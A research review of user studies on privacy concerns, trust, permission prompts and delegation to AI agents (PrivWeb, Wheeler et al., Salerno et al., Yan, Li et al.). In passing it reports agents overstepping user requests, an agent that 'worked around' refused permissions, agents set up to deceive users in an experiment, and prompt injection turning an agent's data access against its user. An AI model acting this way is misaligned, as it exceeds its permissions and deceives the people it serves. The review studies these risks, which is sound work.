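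The autonomy experiment provides some evidence that a useful agent can gain people's trust without easing their privacy concerns. Participants who found the agent useful trusted it more and were more willing to use it. Perceived usefulness helped explain how data access affected trust and willingness to use the agent, but not how it affected privacy concern.

Familiarity can have a similar effect. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners' permission decisions depended partly on how familiar they were with the agent, even though they remained unsure how it used data. A programmer can learn from a hundred good edits that an agent codes well, but not what data its provider stores.

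Users can reasonably treat competence as a reason to trust an agent. Some leaks are mistakes, such as sending a message to the wrong Sarah, and a more capable agent should make fewer of them. Skilled engineers are also better at securing servers, and one PrivWeb interviewee considered companies' technical ability. Months of use without trouble are some evidence too, at least about harms the user would notice.

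But many leaks don't stop an agent from doing its task well, and the most thorough model in Goel and Gurevych's tests also leaked the most. Some of the worst outcomes, such as a provider keeping data longer than the user expects, would not affect the quality of the agent's work.

The problem is especially awkward for agents meant to protect privacy. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) found both a lack of trust and misplaced confidence in agents that would manage people's privacy across many accounts. Participants liked the idea of an agent that would watch over all their accounts and save them effort, but it would need broad access to personal data, and a prompt injection could turn that access against the user. The paper warns that people who hand over so much may also lose the ability to notice when the agent makes a mistake or oversteps. It argues that this risk is likely but does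 not measure how often it happens.

### Trust in a human-like agent

Some people trust a machine because it behaves like a person. In *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people aged 62 to 85 who lived alone in New York City and had used an Amazon Echo Show, a smart speaker with a screen and the voice assistant Alexa, for at least five weeks. The interviews took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so they are about an older kind of assistant, not an agent built on a language model.

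Most of the evidence about trust comes from one 62-year-old woman, who said of her device, "I probably trust her more than I trust a lot of people." She decorated it with white stones and a flower, and said good morning and good night to it nearly every day. She trusted it to watch her while she slept, in case she sleepwalked. She also asked it questions she preferred not to ask her family, because it didn't judge her.

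Cuadra and colleagues describe this as confusing trust in people with trust in a device. Like a telephone, Alexa sends information to others, in this case Amazon and the developers of Alexa's apps. The woman knew Amazon only as a company that delivers packages, and none of the five thought of its employees as developing or monitoring Alexa. She also didn't want anyone to think she was "crazy" because of her questions, but Amazon stored them by default, and anyone with the account's password could look them up. A relative who helped set up such a device could easily have the password.

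Her trust was still reasonable in some respects, since the device kept her company and did not gossip or think less of her. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a philosophy paper, cites other researchers' experiments in which people felt better after sharing personal information with AI agents and robots, much as they do after confiding in a person. Cuadra and colleagues also see potential benefits for health care, since people may tell a device they trust about symptoms they would otherwise keep to themselves.

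A distinction from the philosophy of privacy also supports her view that telling a machine differs from telling a sister. Register and colleagues separate "weak access", in which a system only acquires information, from "strong access", in which someone perceives or understands it. On this view, if no person hears a question put to Alexa, nobody forms an opinion of whoever asked it, and part of what privacy protects remains intact.

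The distinction also shows the flaw in her reasoning, because weak access can lead to strong access whenever a person opens the records. Even if nobody opens them, a company could use the data in an automated decision about a loan or a job. Register and colleagues leave open whether future AI agents could have strong access. They think this could happen relatively soon if strong access requires only understanding what information means.

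A friend's warmth is some evidence of discretion, because people usually don't want to expose someone they care about. An assistant's friendly voice has no such link to its provider's data practices. Amazon could start keeping recordings for twice as long without making Alexa sound any less friendly. Companies have a commercial reason to make agents human-like, since people use such agents more and tell them more. The voice may also draw attention away from the company. In the hotel-booking study, none of the participants had drawn ChatGPT's provider, and they worried less about ChatGPT, although the familiar Expedia brand may have been the reason.

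A human-like manner doesn't always produce trust. Register and colleagues cite studies in which people felt uneasy with robots or AI agents and shared less with them, perhaps because the machine seemed almost human but not quite. This unease may fade with familiarity, but it may last longer if it comes from privacy worries.

This kind of trust can also become more selective. During the interview, Cuadra and colleagues used cards to set out who would receive each kind of data and under what conditions. The woman who trusted Alexa more than many people then accepted some of these data flows and rejected others. For example, she thought it was appropriate for an Amazon employee to receive the questions she had asked, but not her answers to a health questionnaire.

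## Do privacy worries change what people let agents do?

A user can trust or distrust an agent without changing what they hand over to it, so to test whether worry holds people back, researchers need to measure concern and delegation for the same person and task. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) did this with 289 US adults in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Participants worried much more about some tasks than others, but worry by itself did not predict how much they would let an agent do.

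### Forty-five tasks in nine areas of life

Wheeler and colleagues recruited participants between April and July 2026, first through their own networks and then on Prolific. All of them had used AI before, 54% used language models at least once a day, and 62% had a positive view of AI. The sample therefore leaves out people whose worries have kept them from ever using AI.

The researchers wrote five scenarios for each of nine areas of life. Each participant read one randomly chosen scenario from each area, which produced 2,601 ratings. One finance scenario described combining information from bank accounts, investments and financial apps. Participants said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from "none" (scored 0) to "the entire amount" (4). After the other questions on each scenario, they rated two concerns from 1 to 5: that third parties would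 get their data, and that the AI would learn or infer sensitive things about them.

People gave nearly the same answer to the questions about sharing and inference (the correlation was 0.91), so the researchers averaged the two for their main analysis. Although these are different risks, participants seem to have treated them as one general worry about privacy.

| Area of life | Privacy concern (1 to 5) | How much the AI should do (0 to 4) |
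| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health and emotional support | 3.32 | 1.51 |
| Personal finance | 3.32 | 2.07 |
| Medicine and physical health | 3.16 | 1.95 |
| Work | 3.09 | 1.96 |
| Creative work | 2.46 | 1.93 |
| Learning | 2.34 | 2.26 |

Mental health and finance caused equal concern, but participants wanted no automation in 31.8% of the mental health ratings and 18.7% of the finance ratings. Creative work caused little concern, but participants wanted the AI to do slightly less of it than of their finances, presumably because many people want to write their own journal or story and few enjoy looking for unused subscriptions. In line with this, participants who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation.

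### What the adjusted model estimates

These averages reflect privacy along with every other difference between a journal and a bank statement. Wheeler and colleagues therefore used a regression model to estimate how desired automation changes with one attitude while the others stay the same. The model used 2,366 ratings from 263 people and accounted for the tendency of a person's nine ratings to be similar.

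Suppose two people are considering the agent that combines their bank accounts. They match on trust, expected savings and everything else in the model, except that one is a point more worried about privacy. The model predicts that the more worried person will want 0.003 points more automation (p = .862), which is practically zero. If they instead differ only by one point in trust, it predicts that the more trusting person will want 0.473 points more, almost half a step on the scale.

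The estimate for privacy is fairly precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.036 to 0.043 for each point of concern, so the most and least worried people, who are four points apart, would differ by no more than about 0.17 points. A second model, which used all 2,601 ratings and treated them as ordered categories, allows for a larger effect. In that model, each point of concern multiplied the odds of wanting more automation by 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.05. At the lower end, the most worried people would have about 43% lower odds than the least worried (0.87⁴ ≈ 0.57).

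However, both models hold trust constant. If worry makes people trust an agent less, and lower trust makes them delegate less, then worry does affect delegation, but a comparison of people with equal trust can't show it. The total effect of one point of concern would be roughly

*b* + *a* × 0.473

where *b* is the direct effect (0.003) and *a* is the change in trust that the extra concern causes. The paper doesn't estimate *a*. If it were −0.3, for example, each point of concern would reduce desired automation by about 0.14 points. The most worried people would then want over half a point less than the least worried, even though the direct effect was zero.

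Distrust of an agent could also cause privacy worries, rather than result from them. If so, holding trust constant rightly removes a misleading link between worry and what people let agents do. A survey that asks about trust and worry at the same time can't show which came first.

The model also controls for how far people want the AI to take the lead, which is close to how much they want it to do. The estimate would therefore also exclude any effect of worry on that preference.

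The choices were also hypothetical. Nobody connected a bank account, and the short scenarios didn't list the data an agent would read. People often have only a vague idea of what agents collect, so some may have chosen a level of automation without considering that they would be sharing data. Participants who wanted little or no automation could select concern about their data, or discomfort about sharing it, as a reason. Those answers would be more direct evidence of whether privacy worries affected their choices, but the paper doesn't report them.

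Worry didn't make people less likely to pay for an agent, either. Among those willing to make a one-time payment, each extra point of concern was associated with an offer about 8% higher. People may worry more and pay more when a task matters to them.

Some participants set conditions instead of refusing. One wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment." Wheeler and colleagues see a preference for this limited autonomy in the written answers, but of the 2,156 answers they could classify, only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the user. Others may have wanted the final say without mentioning it, since the question only asked how the AI should perform the task.

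### Worry, distrust and the intention to keep using an agent

*Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework*, a March 2026 survey of 436 OpenClaw users, estimates how privacy concern relates to intention to keep using OpenClaw through distrust. Users whose privacy concern was one standard deviation higher had about 0.24 standard deviations more distrust, after adjustment for how risky and how opaque they found OpenClaw. One standard deviation more distrust went with 0.22 standard deviations less intention to keep using it. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.05 standard deviations, which is very small.

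The simple correlation between privacy concern and intention was −0.26. Worried users also saw more risk in OpenClaw, found it harder to understand and liked it less, and any of these could explain part of the correlation.

This model contained no direct path from privacy concern to intention, so it could not have detected a direct effect. Wheeler and colleagues' model estimated the direct effect but excluded any effect through trust. The results are therefore compatible. Worry may slightly reduce people's use of agents by making them distrustful, but otherwise have little effect.

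Both surveys could easily underestimate the effect. Everyone in the OpenClaw survey had already used it, so the survey excluded people who had rejected it over privacy before trying it. Most respondents intended to continue using it (the average was 3.90 out of 5). In addition, the questions about distrust dealt with reliability and unease about depending on the agent, and none mentioned data.

### Are non-users staying away because of privacy?

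*AI is from the devil* (Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 422 people, mostly in Europe and South Africa. Of these, 121 didn't use chatbots at all, 138 used only online services such as ChatGPT, and 163 ran a chatbot on their own computer. Most of this last group used online services too.

About three-quarters of non-users would be at least moderately worried if a chatbot service had access to data about their physical health, compared with just under half of users. But worry doesn't seem to be the main reason non-users stay away. When asked why they didn't use chatbots, 65% said they had no need or opportunity, and only 10% mentioned a lack of trust, which included distrust of the answers. Non-users may worry more partly because they haven't had the reassurance of using a chatbot and noticing no harm.

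US polling has found similar results. The Next Web reports that 51% of US adults don't use chatbots, and that 60% of these non-users say it's because they aren't interested.

The users in Zufferey and colleagues' survey seemed more concerned with privacy than non-users. When asked what would make them stop, 53% of users gave a privacy-related reason, such as a data leak or a company selling their data, while 14% said nothing would. Question order probably explains some of this difference. Non-users gave their reasons near the start of the survey, while users answered after many questions about sensitive data, which the researchers acknowledge could have influenced them.

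Many users also said they would stop using a service under conditions that already existed. Some would quit if it stored their personal data, which online chatbots commonly do. One woman would stop if chatbots began "revealing things to me about stuff I've done in my past," which memory features are designed to do. Zufferey and colleagues suggest that this is either the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about privacy but keep using services that threaten it, or that users don't know how the services handle data. In the second case, users are acting consistently with their values but misunderstand what the services do.

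### What people tell pollsters

Large polls show widespread privacy worries alongside growing use of AI. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 71% of US adults expected AI to make people's personal information less secure, and 49% used chatbots, up substantially since the summer of 2024. At least 20% of adults must therefore both use chatbots and expect this harm (71 + 49 − 100 = 20).

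These polls are about AI in general, and a general worry may have little to do with any particular task. In Which?'s *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI* (2026), 72% of respondents worried about the security of the data they share, most commonly because criminals might hack it and use it to scam them. A person with this fear has no obvious reason to let an agent plan a trip but not sort their email, because a hacker could attack either service.

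Polls that ask about delegation find much more reluctance. In late June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens what they would let AI do without human review or oversight. Negotiating the price of a major purchase was among the most acceptable tasks, but only 28% said they would definitely or probably allow it. In Britain, 72% of adults told YouGov in December 2025 that they wouldn't trust AI to act for them without their approval.

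Research by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, found that 13% of consumers would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, and that willingness fell as the AI's autonomy rose. It also found that 16% of consumers, some of whom may be among the 13%, already used AI to help with their finances. One in five of these users, or about 3% of all consumers, had uploaded personal financial documents.

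The reported answers don't show how much of this reluctance comes from privacy worries. Someone may keep an agent away from their bank account because it might read their transactions, or because it might send money to the wrong person.

### Separate machines, coded names and refusal

Privacy worries can change how people use an agent without stopping them from using it. The 15 experienced users whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed for PrivWeb described several precautions. The table lists them and adds what each can and can't protect.

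| Precaution | What it can protect | What it leaves exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private browsing window | Saved logins and browsing history | Every page the agent opens in that window |
| VPN or separate network | The user's usual internet address | The contents of pages and files |
| Sandbox (a restricted area of a computer) or separate machine | Files and accounts kept elsewhere | Whatever the user gives the agent for the task |
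| Separate account | Years of old messages and orders | Everything the new account handles |
| Coded names | The identities of people and organizations | The rest of the text, which may still identify them |
| Made-up details | The real details | Any real detail the task can't do without |

One participant replaced the names of people and organizations in work documents with codes and put the real names back after the writing was done. This hides the names from the provider as well as from other recipients, which a private browsing window doesn't do. But a document that describes "Company A" as the only ferry operator on a named island still identifies the company. Such clues are also hard to remove, as participants in *Beyond PII* found when they rewrote online comments.

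Another participant used an agent on a physically isolated home computer and wanted separate accounts for it. An isolated computer protects files unrelated to the task, but the agent can still access the data the task requires.

Zhang and colleagues call some of these measures common, but they usually cite only one person for each. One participant used private browsing, separate networks and a list of approved apps, and cleared browsing history and session data to leave less for the agent to find. Some of these skilled users felt they had lost control even with such precautions available.

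Precautions can also lead people to delegate more. Among the software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more likely to grant a permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Three interviewees said they were less attentive to requests in such environments. A worried developer who isolates an agent may give it more freedom than a relaxed colleague who doesn't. If this is common, surveys could show no link between worry and delegation even when worry strongly affects people's behavior.

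Chatbot users who also ran a model on their own computer show a similar pattern. Half of them gave privacy as a reason for using the local model, yet the group shared more with online services than people who used only those services. For example, 80% had shared something about their mental health, compared with 46% of online-only users. They were also heavier users in general, so the local model may not have made them more open.

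Other people use AI less. In a June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults for King's College London and the research program RAi UK, more than 40% said they limited their use. Members of Gen Z were more likely than older generations to use AI regularly, but also more likely to limit their use and to think AI had more risks than benefits. Dividing people into users and non-users therefore hides the fact that people can use AI often but reluctantly.

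### Clicking through permission prompts

Once an agent is running, worry can affect how carefully people read its permission prompts. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the real figure is probably higher because the answers were self-reported.

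The practitioners' answers also depended on how the question was worded. While 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, so at least 24 people said only the first. Some may have meant that they checked the part they considered important, since 31.8% looked at which file the request named and 25.2% focused on the command or title.

Practitioners were most careful about requests that could cause damage. Among them, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to protect a computer, but it is less effective for privacy because requests that only read data may get less scrutiny.

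Time pressure and repetition also made interviewees pay less attention. One said that reviewing every request defeated the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something." Another was quite concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. A third said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work and read nothing the agent produced.

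Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because a well-behaved agent would mostly make reasonable requests. They also cite a more worrying experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped.

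Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference. If software predicts future permissions from past clicks, it may keep granting access that the user approved only because they were tired or in a hurry. Privacy researchers face the same problem, because an approved prompt looks the same in a log whether the user wanted to share the data, didn't read the request or thought that refusing would be useless.

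### Is privacy resignation a mistake?

Privacy resignation is the belief that one's data is already exposed or beyond control, so protecting it is pointless. Resigned people still care about their privacy, unlike people who are indifferent. Resignation also differs from fatigue, in which a person thinks protection would work but is too tired to keep making decisions.

The evidence on agents contains hints of all three. One practitioner crossed their fingers when an agent worked unsupervised and said, "just hope it does the right thing." A participant in the hotel-booking study assumed that Google collects all of people's data anyway. But no survey in this section asked agent users whether they thought protection was pointless, so the share who are resigned is unknown. Even the 14% of chatbot users who said that nothing would make them stop could include people who don't mind, people who have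 given up and people who find the service too useful to lose.

The privacy calculus helps to show when resignation is reasonable. A precaution is worth taking if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *h* > *c*

where *p*₀ is the probability of harm without the precaution, *p*₁ the probability with it, *h* how bad the harm would be and *c* the cost of the precaution in time, money or convenience. A resigned person believes that *p*₀ and *p*₁ are about equal. No precaution then seems worthwhile, however serious the harm, so someone can be very worried about privacy and still do nothing.

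For some risks, this belief is roughly right. Opting out doesn't undo past training, and deleting data doesn't always remove all of it. Refusing an agent's request may not work as expected either. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study rejected several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee said, although the agent may have found an alternative that respected the refusal.

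Many people also doubt that AI companies or the government will protect them. Good Morning America reported a CNN poll in which 69% of Americans trusted AI companies only "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users. In the Pew data, 67% were skeptical that the government would regulate AI effectively. Kate Devlin of King's College London argues that people need meaningful ways to consent to the use of AI. If they lack them, their resignation is partly realistic, and telling them to be more careful won't change their situation.

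But resignation can also come from a factual mistake. For example, most of the ChatGPT users in the "fair game" interviews didn't know they could opt out of training. Imperfect precautions can still help, as deletion did in the tests by Jarin and colleagues.

Resignation is least reasonable when people treat exposure to one recipient as exposure to everyone. Meta already had Matt Robb's address before he let Muse handle the sale of his keyboard. Someone in his position could correctly think it was too late to keep the address from Meta and conclude that "always allow" made no difference. But the buyer didn't have the address, and Robb might have kept it that way by reading a permission prompt and refusing it.

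## Do notices and controls correct users' beliefs or only reassure them?

A permission prompt protects someone like Robb only if it gives him a correct idea of what the agent is about to do. Researchers have built several tools to do this, but they have mostly tested them by asking people how they feel. Ratings of concern can't distinguish people who worry less because they now understand where their data goes from people who worry less because a panel on the screen looks protective.

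### How PrivWeb hides data from an agent

PrivWeb, the add-on from Zhang and colleagues, sits between the browser and the agent. When the agent requests a page's code or a screenshot, PrivWeb collects and numbers every piece of text on the page. Qwen3-8b, a small language model on the user's computer, identifies the personal details and returns their numbers. PrivWeb then deletes those details from the code before the agent receives it. For an agent that uses screenshots, PrivWeb redraws the page without the details and takes a screenshot of that version.

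Suppose an agent is fetching a receipt for student fees, one of the tasks in the trial described below. The university's page also shows the student's name and bank account number. PrivWeb draws a box around each for about three seconds and lists them in a side panel. It hides the name without interrupting the agent, but for the account number it pauses the agent until the student chooses "Allow" or "Deny". If PrivWeb misses something, the student can click it to hide it.

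Zhang and colleagues tested the model on the 107 sessions they had recorded themselves. Its average accuracy was 75.4%.

| Kind of information | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Address, location, demographic details, health, finances | 100% |
| Phone number | 92.9% |
| Email | 85.7% |
| Time | 83.3% |
| Name | 75.0% |
| ID | 72.5% |
| Online identity | 71.1% |
| Educational record | 70.7% |
| Affiliation | 63.0% |

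The simple average of the 13 kinds is about 86%, so the overall figure is presumably lower because the harder kinds appeared more often. If accuracy means the share of items found, the model missed about 540 of the 2,189 items, or five per session. PrivWeb is supposed to pause the agent for IDs and online identities, but the model missed more than a quarter of them. When it misses one, the user doesn't see a box or a prompt.

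PrivWeb also can't find text inside images or embedded PDFs, which an agent may still be able to read from a screenshot. GPT-4o was more accurate than the local model (82.1%), but using it would mean sending the unfiltered page to OpenAI. The local model took 6.4 seconds per page. At 19 steps per task, that could add two minutes if every step required a new scan.

### What did 14 people think of it?

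The trial's 14 participants had an average age of 23 and didn't need any experience with agents. Each did six tasks, two with each of three versions. The full version had notices and controls, the second had only notices, and the third had neither. Participants rated each version on seven-point scales.

| Rating | *p* | Kendall's *W* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduces privacy concerns | < .001 | 0.58 |
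| Reduces disclosure of personal information | < .001 | 0.53 |
| Reduces disclosure of unnecessary information | .003 | 0.41 |
| Frustration | .015 | 0.30 |
| Trust | .030 | 0.25 |
| Perceived control | .06 | 0.21 |
| General user experience | .10 | 0.16 |
| Willingness to use | .50 | 0.05 |

Kendall's *W* measures how far participants agreed in ranking the versions, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone ranked them identically). The paper gives *W* only for the significant results, but the others follow from its test statistics:

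*W* = χ² / (*n*(*k* − 1))

Here *n* is the number of participants (14) and *k* is the number of versions (3). For perceived control, the result is 5.778/28 ≈ 0.21. Trust and perceived control therefore differed about equally among the versions, although only the difference in trust was statistically significant. A trial this small could easily miss a real effect on perceived control.

Willingness to use the agent barely differed between versions, but 13 of the 14 participants preferred the full one. Someone can prefer one version without wanting to use an agent at all. One participant said they wouldn't let an agent directly control their computer. Another cared mainly about results, saying, "If it performs well, I trust it." Participants may also have guessed which version the researchers had designed and favored it out of politeness.

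Notices without controls frustrated people more than the version with both notices and controls. One participant was uncomfortable being told that the agent was about to use private data when they couldn't stop it, and said, "It's almost better not to tell me anything at all." Zhang and colleagues conclude from the interviews that awareness without control is worse than no awareness. Their ratings don't establish this, because they report no significant difference in frustration between the version with only notices and the version with neither.

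The trial didn't test whether participants' beliefs became more accurate. Participants could see what PrivWeb had caught but not what it had missed, so their ratings of how well it reduced disclosure reflected how protective it looked. The 75.4% figure comes from the researchers' own sessions, and the researchers don't report how many items PrivWeb missed during the trial. They do report that participants seldom clicked on a missed item to hide it. At one point they take this as a sign that the automatic protection was enough, but elsewhere they suggest that constant checking was tiring and that people assumed the agent might need the information.

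The boxes may also have led people to think that the unmarked details were harmless. Researchers could check this by asking people after each task what the agent had read and comparing their answers with a log. If people were worse at naming the details PrivWeb missed when other details were boxed, PrivWeb would have reassured them while making their beliefs about the agent less accurate.

### What students learned from a privacy panel

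Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (March 2026) studied privacy learning in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, though with a chatbot rather than an agent. They gave ten US computer science students a copy of ChatGPT's interface with a privacy panel. If a student tried to send a message containing personal details, such as a name or a Social Security number, the panel held it back and listed the details it had found. The student could replace each one with a label, a made-up value or something vaguer, or send the message unchanged. The panel also had shortcuts to the training opt-out and memory settings, and answers to five common privacy questions.

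The students summarized documents and drafted emails in two sessions, first without the panel and a few days later with it. They also completed surveys at least a week before and a week after the sessions. In the first survey, all ten wrote that people can protect sensitive information by leaving it out. But in the session without the panel, eight showed no sign of considering this and gave the chatbot most of the sensitive details in their materials. With the panel, most of the students hid or left out most of the details.

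In the final survey, all ten students mentioned replacing details with labels, made-up values or vaguer ones, compared with three at the start. Their ideas about what makes information sensitive, and why it matters, changed little. Seven were concerned at the start about what happens to data after it reaches the company, and seven were at the end. Only two students had opened the common questions, and only one read any of the answers. One student said the study had taught her that companies could train models on private data. Overall, the students learned the techniques they had practiced but little about where their data goes.

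The panel also misled three students, who at first thought it had already hidden the details it listed. Anyone who pressed "send" at that point would have sent the real details while believing they were hidden, which is worse than having no panel.

The memory setting could have misled students too. In this copy of ChatGPT, "memory" meant the last seven messages, but the real feature carries facts from one conversation to another. A student who learned about memory from this setting might have concluded that it lasts for only one conversation, as some of the Chinese ChatGPT users believed. The study doesn't report whether any students did.

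Every student used the panel in the second session, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The study also didn't test what the students did once the panel was gone. The improvement may not last without it, because in the first session the students already knew one way to protect data and mostly didn't use it.

In a companion paper, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), the same researchers explain that they deliberately left health and financial details out of the panel to see whether students would protect these themselves. They found that the panel encouraged students to protect information by hand as well as with its buttons. A note reminded students that the panel's list might be incomplete. This is some evidence that a tool with gaps doesn't always make people careless.

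The panel suits a chatbot because the user has to press "send". An agent may transmit a new page at every step, so a similar panel would have to interrupt the user constantly or, like PrivWeb, handle most cases automatically.

### Why can a warning raise trust?

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, February 2026) reported how 303 people responded to warnings while an agent was misleading them. The participants were mostly well educated, and about half used language models every day. Each did three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. In every task, the researchers set up the agent to mislead its user or act against their interests, usually by simulating an outsider's interference. Two of the nine tasks involved a leak of personal information.

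Participants received one of three kinds of warning. With a single notice at the start, which only 24% noticed, they spotted something odd 8.6% of the time. This rose to 20.0% with a small reminder beside every answer and to 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. Fewer people could say what was wrong, 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert.

The order of these results is plausible, but the numbers are less certain. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people, while its tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The study also counted people as "noticing" if they were unsure whether they had seen anything odd. Every agent was misleading, so the study can't show how often the alert would make people suspect an honest one. Every group saw a warning, so the effect of the opening notice is unknown.

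The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. In a task about writing a cover letter, 40% of people who saw the alert noticed a problem, compared with 6.3% of those who saw the opening notice. In the email task, which involved a leak, the rate rose only from 9.3% to 15%. If the tables are right, about 20 people saw the alert in each task, so 15% is three people. The pattern still makes sense, because rereading a letter is easy, while finding a leak may require looking through messages the user didn't know the agent had sent.

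People who saw reminders or alerts but missed the problem often trusted agents more afterward. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety." They apparently took the warnings as a sign that someone was looking after them. The alert was fair evidence that the system had a safeguard, but it appeared because the agent's answer was suspicious, so it was also a reason to doubt that answer.

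Among people who saw the alert, those who missed the deception rated the system more pleasant to use (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed it (3.96). A company that chose its warnings by user satisfaction would therefore get its best scores from the people who had been fooled. For the same reason, higher trust in PrivWeb's full version is weak evidence of better understanding.

Noticing the deception seemed to make people more careful. Over 90% of those who noticed it with the help of reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues asked about this right after the tasks, so it is unknown whether the caution would last. They propose training people with simulated failures, much as pilots train in flight simulators.

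### Predicting what a user would allow

If people ignore or misread many prompts, an agent could ask less often and predict their answers instead. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu and colleagues combined two methods to build such a predictor from the choices people made about the imaginary assistant MIRA.

In one, a language model (OpenAI's o3-mini) takes as input a short description of the person, including age group, use of AI and attitude to privacy, along with the person's past decisions and the task, data and app involved in each. It then predicts whether the person would allow a new request and gives a confidence level for the prediction.

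The other method, collaborative filtering, is common in systems that recommend films or products. It represents each person *u* and each request *r* as a list of numbers, *e*ᵤ and *e*ᵣ, which it adjusts until they fit the known decisions. The prediction depends on their dot product:

score(*u*, *r*) = *e*ᵤ · *e*ᵣ

A score above a threshold means "allow". People who have made similar choices get similar numbers, so one person's refusals affect the predictions for others like them. When the method's confidence is high, as it was for 35% of requests, the software adds its predictions to the language model's input.

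Suppose a user has refused to give a shop their bank account number but has never used a particular tax app. If most people who made similar choices refused to give that app their Social Security number, the language model receives a suggested "deny" along with the user's own history, and will probably refuse on the user's behalf.

The researchers tested the predictor on 7,563 decisions by 181 people, and it was right 85.1% of the time. These people allowed 5,244 of the requests, so a program that always answered "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time. With no past decisions to learn from, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always allowing, though it caught most refusals. Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

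The predictor can also decide only high-confidence cases and leave the rest to the user. The table shows the reported rates applied to 100 requests.

| | Predictor decides everything | Predictor decides only when confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests left for the user | 0 | About 74 |
| Wrong predictions | About 15 | About 1 or 2 |
| Data shared against the user's wishes | About 5 | Not reported |

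The cautious setting therefore removes only about a quarter of the prompts. The other setting removes all of them, but it would share data against the user's wishes in about one in 20 requests.

The predictor did worst where people disagreed most. It was always right about fitness goals but only 59.1% accurate for payment details, mostly because it refused requests that people would have allowed. It was right only 49% of the time, no better than chance, for one user who generally shared data for travel and health but not for shopping and finance. This user seems to have judged each data flow by its context, in line with contextual integrity.

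The test also left out every "ask me next time" answer, because the researchers used only permanent answers as examples of what people wanted. Answers of this kind made up more than half of all decisions when the task needed the data. The 85.1% therefore covers only cases in which people were willing to decide permanently, which are probably easier to predict.

### When is an approval a preference?

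A system that perfectly predicts which data people would choose to share can still share data they would rather protect. MIRA's users often shared unnecessary data because they thought the task needed it, and a predictor trained on their answers would repeat that mistake without giving them a chance to notice it. An assistant that learned from everyday clicks would also learn from approvals users gave when they were tired or in a hurry.

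*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), the experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite, shows how far people's approvals can differ from what they say they want. The 113 participants had no professional background in software. Seven of the agent's 18 actions in the simulated day went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action, another left these decisions to a model, and the third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

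The group that wrote rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than the group that decided about every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the agent was about to act. They then approved most of its requests. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133.

These participants saw about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 in the group that decided about everything, so fatigue from too many prompts doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps they felt safer because they had written rules, but Yan compared the three designs only as wholes, so the experiment can't show whether this was the cause. Some participants may have been happy with the extra actions because the money and messages weren't real. But software trained on their clicks would have learned to let the agent overstep, although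 most of their rules had told the agent to ask.

Too many prompts also do harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that didn't make the consequences clear. The paper argues that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to choose "always allow". A predictor that still asks about uncertain cases is probably safer than "always allow", which applies equally to a fitness goal and a passport number.

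Agents can also reduce permission prompts without guessing what people want. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when the agent may act freely inside a sandbox. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. Someone must still decide whether a hotel should receive a passport number, because that data has to leave the sandbox.

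For decisions like that, a predictor's mistake is harder to undo when it wrongly shares data than when it wrongly refuses. A wrong refusal stalls the task, but the user can still allow the request. If the predictor wrongly shares a phone number with a hotel, the user can revoke the permission, but the hotel already has the number. An assistant could therefore refuse automatically more often than it shares automatically, and ask before it first sends sensitive data to a new recipient. It should also give less weight to an approval made within a second, or to the twentieth approval in an hour, than to a rule the user wrote deliberately.
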